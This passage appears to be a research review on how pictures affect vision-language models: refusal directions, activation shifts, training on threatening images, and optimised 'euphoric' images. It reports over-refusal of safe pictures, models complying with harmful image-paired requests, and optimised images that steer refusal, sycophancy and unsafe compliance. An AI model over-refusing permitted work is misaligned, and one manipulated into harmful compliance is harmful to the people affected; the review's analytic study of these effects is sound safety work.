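The subtraction was essential for some models. Without it, Molmo2 refused 99 per cent of safe pictures. Eight coloured images worked nearly as well as 128, which suggests that the shared component is simple and easy to estimate.

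A model can become less accurate even if it refuses few safe pictures. Qwen3.5 refused the fewest, but its score on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, fell from 50.8 to 38.2 per cent. D'Incà and colleagues call this modest over-refusal, although the model gave about a quarter fewer correct answers. The other four models' scores changed by at most 0.1 points.

The transfer was also uneven for video. When harmless-sounding requests came with unsafe videos, steering raised the refusal rate from 29 to 88 per cent in Qwen3-VL but only from 5 to 12 per cent in InternVL3.5.

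These results show that the model's representations of harmful text and unsafe pictures share a direction that can produce refusal, but not that this direction represents harm. The unsafe pictures are presumably also more unpleasant than the safe ones, so the direction could partly represent unpleasantness. Testing upsetting but harmless pictures, such as funerals and flooded houses, would help to separate harm from unpleasantness.

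### Which way does a picture push?

Zou and colleagues found that pictures move activations toward the safe side, which seems to contradict the high refusal projections in D'Incà and colleagues' study. They used two older models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, and compared each request accompanied by a related picture with the same request accompanied by a caption. The difference in activations is

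m = h(request and picture) − h(request and caption)

They also computed a safety direction s from text by subtracting the average for unsafe requests from the average for safe ones. It points the opposite way from r. The cosine between the average m and s was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. The cosine was also positive for the blank images mentioned earlier, so the picture's content cannot be the only cause.

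Zou and colleagues found a similar result with a classifier they trained on text to separate safe from unsafe requests. It was right about 90 per cent of the time on text, but when the requests came with pictures, it labelled about 95 per cent of the safe ones and 70 per cent of the unsafe ones as safe.

The link between the shift and the model's replies is less certain. The shift correlates with whether the model refuses a request, but some requests may simply be easier to refuse. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the part of m that lay along s. With generated pictures, this lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of harmful replies from 45.4 to 38.0 per cent, so the shift probably affects behaviour.

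However, the model gave harmful replies to 49.2 per cent of the text-only requests, more than with the pictures. Zou and colleagues write that generated pictures slightly raised the rate, but in their averages it rose by more than 0.1 points in only one of five models and fell in three. If the shift toward safety were the main influence on behaviour, most of the models should have given more harmful replies with pictures.

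The two studies' findings may be compatible, because Zou and colleagues measured a change from matched text, whereas D'Incà and colleagues measured the projection of the whole activation, which can be high before any picture is attached. In the two-number example, even the average harmless instruction had a positive projection. A high projection also did not make the models refuse. Gemma 3 had the strongest tendency for safe pictures to align with the refusal direction, yet it refused only 0.1 per cent of them without steering.

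The direction of the shift may also depend on the model. The blank canvas made LLaVA-1.5-7B less careful, which fits the shift toward safety that Zou and colleagues measured in the same model. The canvas made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse more, so that model's activations might move toward refusal instead. Applying Zou and colleagues' comparison to Qwen3-VL-8B would test this.

Zou and colleagues found that prompting the model to check the picture for harm moved its activations toward the unsafe side, for both safe and unsafe requests.

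### Measuring emotion and refusal together

A direct test would attach an unpleasant but harmless picture v to a harmless request q, and compare it with a matched neutral picture n. At the last position before the reply, the experimenter would compute two shifts, where ê is an emotion vector of length 1:

emotion shift = [h(q, v) − h(q, n)] · ê

refusal shift = [h(q, v) − h(q, n)] · r̂

Dividing the second shift by the length of r gives the picture's effect as a fraction of the distance between harmless and harmful text. In the earlier example this distance was 5, so a refusal shift of 0.5 would be a tenth of it.

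The emotion vector and the refusal direction may overlap, which would make the results misleading. If ê and r̂ are the unit vectors along each and ê · r̂ is 0.3, a push of 10 units along the emotion vector adds 3 units along the refusal direction, even if nothing else about refusal has changed. The experimenter should report this overlap and repeat the analysis with the part of the emotion vector that is perpendicular to the refusal direction, ê − (ê · r̂)r̂.

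The safe pictures in Gemma 3 show that the test has to measure behaviour as well as activations. The requests should be borderline, as in the test of photographs proposed earlier. If unpleasant pictures moved activations along the emotion vector but changed neither the refusal projection nor the number of refusals, the model would be handling them differently from harmful text. If the refusal projection and the number of refusals both rose, a separate harmfulness direction could show whether the model also represented the request as more dangerous. The experimenter could then remove the shift along the refusal direction and check whether the extra refusals disappeared.

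Three studies have each tested part of this question on Qwen3-VL-8B. Xing and colleagues showed that emotional faces activate distinguishable emotion vectors in the model, D'Incà and colleagues projected safe and unsafe pictures onto its text refusal direction, and Zhang and colleagues measured its refusals when the image was a blank canvas. None of the three measured both emotion and refusal for the same pictures, so they can't show whether a picture's mood affects refusal.

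### Training on threatening pictures

Threatening pictures can have a different, lasting effect if a model sees them in training. In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used summaries of AI safety papers to generate 700 menacing pictures, such as dark rooms with surveillance cameras and warning signs. They then fine-tuned models on 4,200 neutral questions and answers about the pictures, with questions such as "What does this image show?" None of the training examples contained an instruction to refuse anything.

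Afterwards, the models gave far fewer harmful replies to harmful requests that came with pictures. The average rate across three sets of such requests fell from 39 to 14 per cent in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 69 to 24 per cent in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Two other models showed similar drops, and smaller tests on Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 Vision gave consistent results.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned caution from the threatening pictures. But they don't report training a model on neutral or pleasant pictures with the same kind of questions, so the training format may explain part of the effect. For example, some of the test pictures contain written instructions, and a model that has practised describing pictures might describe the instructions instead of following them.

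Yang and colleagues found almost the same improvement with each of 12 visual styles, from photorealistic to abstract, and concluded that what the pictures show matters more than how they look. But the question format was also the same throughout, so it could equally explain the result. A comparison of four models used to produce the training material gives better evidence for the role of content. With 60 pictures each, material from GPT-4o-mini lowered the rate of harmful replies on one test from 36 to 12 per cent, but material from Gemini 3 Pro lowered it only to 29 per cent. They attribute this to the clearer threats in GPT-4o-mini's pictures. However, the written answers also differed, and Gemini's were nearly four times as long.

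The threat could also have come from the wording of the answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote them from the prompts used to generate the pictures, and those prompts described ominous and menacing scenes. A filter removed examples with openly loaded language, but a neutral description of a surveillance room may still suggest danger. Training one copy of the model on the answers without the pictures, and another on matched answers about pleasant pictures, would separate the effect of the words from that of the pictures.

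Yang and colleagues analysed Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features. One feature became more active after training and was associated with words such as "warning", "harmful" and "refuse". Adding it to the original model reduced harmful replies, and removing it from the trained model increased them. The associated words cover both danger and refusal, so the feature could represent either. Yang and colleagues did not compare it with a refusal direction or an emotion vector.

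The trained models refused only 2 to 3 per cent of the ordinary questions in a general test of visual abilities, fewer than with two other safety methods. Yang and colleagues give no refusal rate for the original models, so it is unclear whether training increased refusals. Ordinary questions are also a weak test of extra caution, which may appear only on borderline requests, as it mostly did with the blank canvas.

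As with Zheng's fine-tuned models, the training changed the weights, so the extra caution remains even without the pictures. These results therefore don't show how a single threatening picture in a prompt affects a model. To measure that, an experimenter would have to take a model without this training and attach either one of the 700 pictures or a calm version of the same scene to borderline requests.

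## Do models prefer some pictures, and does that change what they do?

In most of the experiments so far, people decided which pictures were pleasant, but a model can also rank pictures itself. *AI Wellbeing* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for AI Safety, collected such rankings for pictures, sounds and conversations, then optimised images until a model ranked them above the best ordinary picture. Here, "prefer" means only that a model picks one picture over another when asked. Researchers disagree about whether the choice reflects any feeling.

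### From choices to a scale

The model receives two pictures, A and B, and answers with one letter. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, quotes the question as "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" From many such answers, Ren and colleagues fit a Thurstonian model, which treats the appeal of each picture as a normally distributed quantity with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean is the picture's utility, and the standard deviation allows for answers that vary. In the usual form of such a model, the probability of choosing A is

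P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

The function Φ turns a position on the normal curve into a proportion, reversing the Φ⁻¹ used earlier for the earthquake-damaged buildings.

In an invented example, a model compares pictures of a lake, a chair and a spider, and σ² is 0.5 for each, so the denominator is 1. If the model chooses the lake over the chair 84 per cent of the time, the gap between them is 1.0. If it chooses the chair over the spider 69 per cent of the time, that gap is 0.5. The gap between the lake and the spider should then be 1.5, so the model should choose the lake over the spider 93 per cent of the time. If it does, one number per picture summarises all three comparisons. If it usually chose the spider over the lake, its preferences would be circular and no set of numbers would fit them.

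Comparisons of this kind determine only the differences between scores. Scores of 1, 0 and −0.5 fit the example as well as 11, 10 and 9.5, so the comparisons don't show whether the model would rather see the spider than nothing. That requires a zero point, with experiences that make things better above it and experiences that make things worse below it. One way to find it is to compare bundles of experiences. If the model prefers the lake alone to the lake and the spider together, the spider is below zero, and if adding the chair makes no difference, the chair is at zero.

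Ren and colleagues estimated a zero point and scored conversations relative to it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, formatting data scored +0.50, tedious tasks −0.33 and attempted jailbreaks −1.63. Ren and colleagues also had models compare bundles, and Williams reports that the answers suggest the size of the gaps between scores is meaningful, as well as their order.

Using bundles to find the zero point assumes that a bundle's appeal is the sum of the appeal of its pictures. If a model instead rated a bundle by the average, adding a mildly pleasant picture to a superb one would lower the rating, and the mildly pleasant picture would wrongly appear below zero. So I trust the order of the pictures more than the exact position of zero.

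### Which pictures rank high and low

One model's favourite pictures include mountain lakes, rainforests, happy children and families, sleeping cats, and countryside drawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, according to the study quoted in the blog post *Be Nice to Your AIs, Study Might Suggest* (2026). The lowest-ranked pictures include violence, armed militants, spiders, explosives, screaming faces, skulls, notorious criminals and some politically charged scenes. Among sounds, music had a median score of about +0.8, while speech, animal sounds and environmental noise mostly fell below zero.

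Most people would probably rank the pictures in a similar order, which makes the result hard to interpret. Vision-language models estimate people's valence ratings very accurately, so a model could answer the question by working out which picture would make a person happier. The lowest-ranked pictures also include weapons and criminals, which a model may have learned to treat as inappropriate. It would be more informative to use pictures that separate these explanations, such as a sad but acceptable photograph of a funeral or a cheerful one of people at a shooting range.

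The study covered 56 models across tests with pictures, text and sound, so the number that ranked pictures may be smaller. According to Williams, the choices of larger and more capable models fitted a single scale better. Ren and colleagues also asked models to rate how happy each experience had made them, from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the correlation between these ratings and the scores from paired choices averaged 0.47, and it was higher in more capable models.

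A correlation of 0.47 means that one measure accounts for about 22 per cent of the variation in the other, which is not much for two questions about happiness. The correlation also measures consistency within each model, so two models could each be perfectly consistent and still rank the same pictures differently.

The wording of the question could matter too. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found that models generally gave inconsistent answers to questions about wellbeing when the questions were reworded without changing their meaning. It also found that models' stated preferences often matched their behaviour, though only in certain models.

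The models' activations also contain information about the rankings. Ren and colleagues trained probes on 12 open models to predict the utility scores, and the probes predicted 82.9 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 84.6 per cent for the scale fitted to the choices themselves. Williams notes that this information was present before anyone asked the model to compare anything. But the researchers did not steer along the direction the probes found, so it is unclear whether the models use that direction when they choose.

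### Images optimised to be preferred

To find the limits of these preferences, Ren and colleagues made images they call "euphorics". They started with random noise, then repeatedly adjusted the pixels to make the model more likely to prefer the image. They also reversed the process to make "dysphorics", which the model ranks as low as possible. They advise other researchers not to scale up work on dysphorics, in case the images harm the models.

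People see only coloured noise in the finished images, but the models describe the pleasing ones as kittens, baby pandas, a woman holding a laughing baby, or a Buddha in a garden. They describe the displeasing ones as distorted faces, blood and crawling ants.

*AI "Euphorics" Experiments* (2026), a blog's walk-through of the paper, reports that in Qwen2.5-VL-72B the score of an image being optimised rose from about −2 to about +4.5, passing the best natural picture early in the process. When researchers mixed 30 images with 644 written descriptions, the pleasing images ranked above at least 97 per cent of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured".

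The researchers had optimised the images to win comparisons, so it is no surprise that the images won. The comparison with text is also odd, because the picture is in the model's input while the sentence describes something that has not happened. A model could rank the picture higher for that reason, without valuing it more than a cure for cancer.

Changes in measures the researchers did not optimise are better evidence. With pleasing images, the average self-rating rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and the models' open-ended writing became more positive. The share of test conversations without a clearly negative score rose from 79.3 to 96.3 per cent. *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) reports that models were also less likely to end a conversation. With displeasing images, the writing became bleak, with one model describing the future in a single word, "grim".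 The share of clearly negative experiences nearly tripled.

Ren and colleagues argue that these measures moved together because they reflect a common factor. That factor could simply be what the image appears to show. If a model processes the noise as an intensely cheerful scene, happier ratings and happier writing would both follow. Ordinary happy pictures had a similar effect on the stories Qwen3-VL-4B wrote. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the model its own text description of the noise instead of the image and measuring how much of the effect remains.

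The pleasing images caused no meaningful drop in performance on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, conversation, instruction-following and programming, which rules out general confusion as the explanation.

### Coming back for more

Another experiment tested whether models would seek out the images. A model chose repeatedly among four options that looked alike, and after each choice it saw an image from a hidden set. The four sets were pleasing optimised images, good natural pictures, poor natural pictures and displeasing optimised images. The model had to try each option once before it could choose freely.

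Over 100 rounds, Qwen2.5-VL-32B chose the option that led to the pleasing optimised images 61 per cent of the time, Qwen3-VL-32B 78 per cent and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 82 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. These choices are stronger evidence of a preference than ratings are, because the models had to learn from experience which option led to which images.

One possible weakness is that language models tend to repeat patterns in their input, so a model might pick an option early and then keep repeating that choice. If the experimenters shuffled the options between runs, repetition alone would lead to the pleasing images only about a quarter of the time on average.

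The Center for AI Safety calls this behaviour addiction-like, which is a stronger claim than these percentages support. Someone who picks the same favourite four times out of five when nothing discourages that choice is not addicted. Addiction usually involves continuing despite some downside, so a closer test would add a growing downside to the preferred option, for example by attaching an increasingly tedious task to it.

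Compliance with unsafe requests was slightly higher when pleasing images were on offer, in most cases by less than 5 percentage points.

### Why this says little about photographs

An optimised image shows that some arrangement of pixels has an effect. The images in this study measure 256 by 256 pixels, and with three colour values per pixel that gives 196,608 numbers to adjust. If U(x) is the score of image x, the optimisation looks for something close to

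max U(x) over all possible images

whereas the effect of ordinary pictures depends on the average of U(x) over the photographs people actually attach. The maximum can be very high even if nearly every photograph has a score close to zero.

An image optimised for one model also has little or no effect on another, so it probably exploits details of how the first model processes pixels. A beach photograph isn't optimised for any model, so if it changes behaviour, it more likely does so through what it shows.

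*VISOR++* (2025) also describes images optimised to change behaviour, in this case by pushing a VLM's activations roughly where adding a steering vector would. The images change behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy. Because they are optimised for that effect, they belong with the attack pictures described at the start, even when their purpose is benign. The edited product photographs are an intermediate case, since the researchers optimised them to be chosen but kept them realistic.

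For ordinary pictures, the useful comparison in the four-option experiment is between the good and the poor natural sets. A clear preference for the good set would show that a model chooses pleasant pictures when choosing between pictures, but not that an incidental picture affects its other decisions. Zheng's investment game could test whether picture preferences affect other decisions if each model first ranked the pictures itself. If a model's own ranking predicted its stock choices better than the volunteers' ratings did, its preferences would plausibly be part of the cause.

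### Is it valence?

Ren and colleagues describe their results as "functional" pleasure and pain, and write that today's systems are not necessarily conscious. The Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* states that the paper is agnostic about consciousness. Williams accepts that consciousness can be set aside, but objects that the evidence does not yet establish even functional valence, meaning states that play the same causal role as pleasant and unpleasant feelings, whether or not anyone experiences them.

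He grants that the models have internal states that can be positive or negative, vary in strength and respond systematically to input. But these conditions are easy to meet. A preference would meet them, as would a judgement that something is bad, a belief about how someone feels, or the information an actor needs to play a character in pain. A calm chess player can keep track of who is winning without feeling pleasure or distress.

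Williams therefore looks for more demanding signs, such as whether the state makes the model seek more of what is pleasant and less of what is unpleasant. Ren and colleagues gave models a function that ended the conversation, and models tended to use it more in conversations with low scores. Williams says this comes closest of the existing tests to looking for such signs, but the strength of the relationship varied greatly between models. Another possible explanation is that a model had learned which topics are inappropriate, and so ended those conversations and reported that they made it sad. The low score for jailbreaks fits this explanation, because safety training targets those conversations.

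He adds that ending a conversation shows avoidance but not pursuit, which is the other half of the pattern. The repeated choice of pleasing images seems to be some evidence of pursuit, though only in three related models and with artificial images. No one has yet tested whether a model acts to change its own state without changing its situation, as a person does by taking a painkiller.

A utility scale can also summarise a model's choices without helping to cause them. Williams cites work by Gilg and colleagues (2026) that comes closer to showing a causal role. They found a direction that tracked which tasks a model preferred, and steering along it changed Gemma 3 27B's choices. But removing the direction barely changed the model's natural choices, and steering had no effect in a larger Qwen model.

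It is also unclear whether any such state belongs to the model itself. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude reuses the same emotion representations for itself, the user and characters in a story. Williams thinks this counts against treating these representations as the model's own feelings. The philosopher Jeff Sebo similarly told Gioino that the model may be representing what a helpful assistant would feel. Ren acknowledged to Gioino that training might have produced the expressions of wellbeing, but pointed to other tendencies that developers probably did not train, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later.

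Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea of AI welfare more broadly in *AI Welfare Is Bullshit*. In response to their doubts about measurement, Jhaveri and colleagues propose tests for when researchers may attribute such a state to a model. They also argue that these states matter for safety because they predict behaviour.

Several findings about pictures do not depend on how this dispute is resolved. Models' choices between experiences are consistent enough to predict their other choices. An optimised image can change a model's self-ratings, its writing and its willingness to continue a conversation, while leaving its test scores almost unchanged. Three models also learned to return to the option that led to such images. A developer who wants to prevent such manipulation has the same problem whether the image pleases the model or only makes it behave as if pleased.
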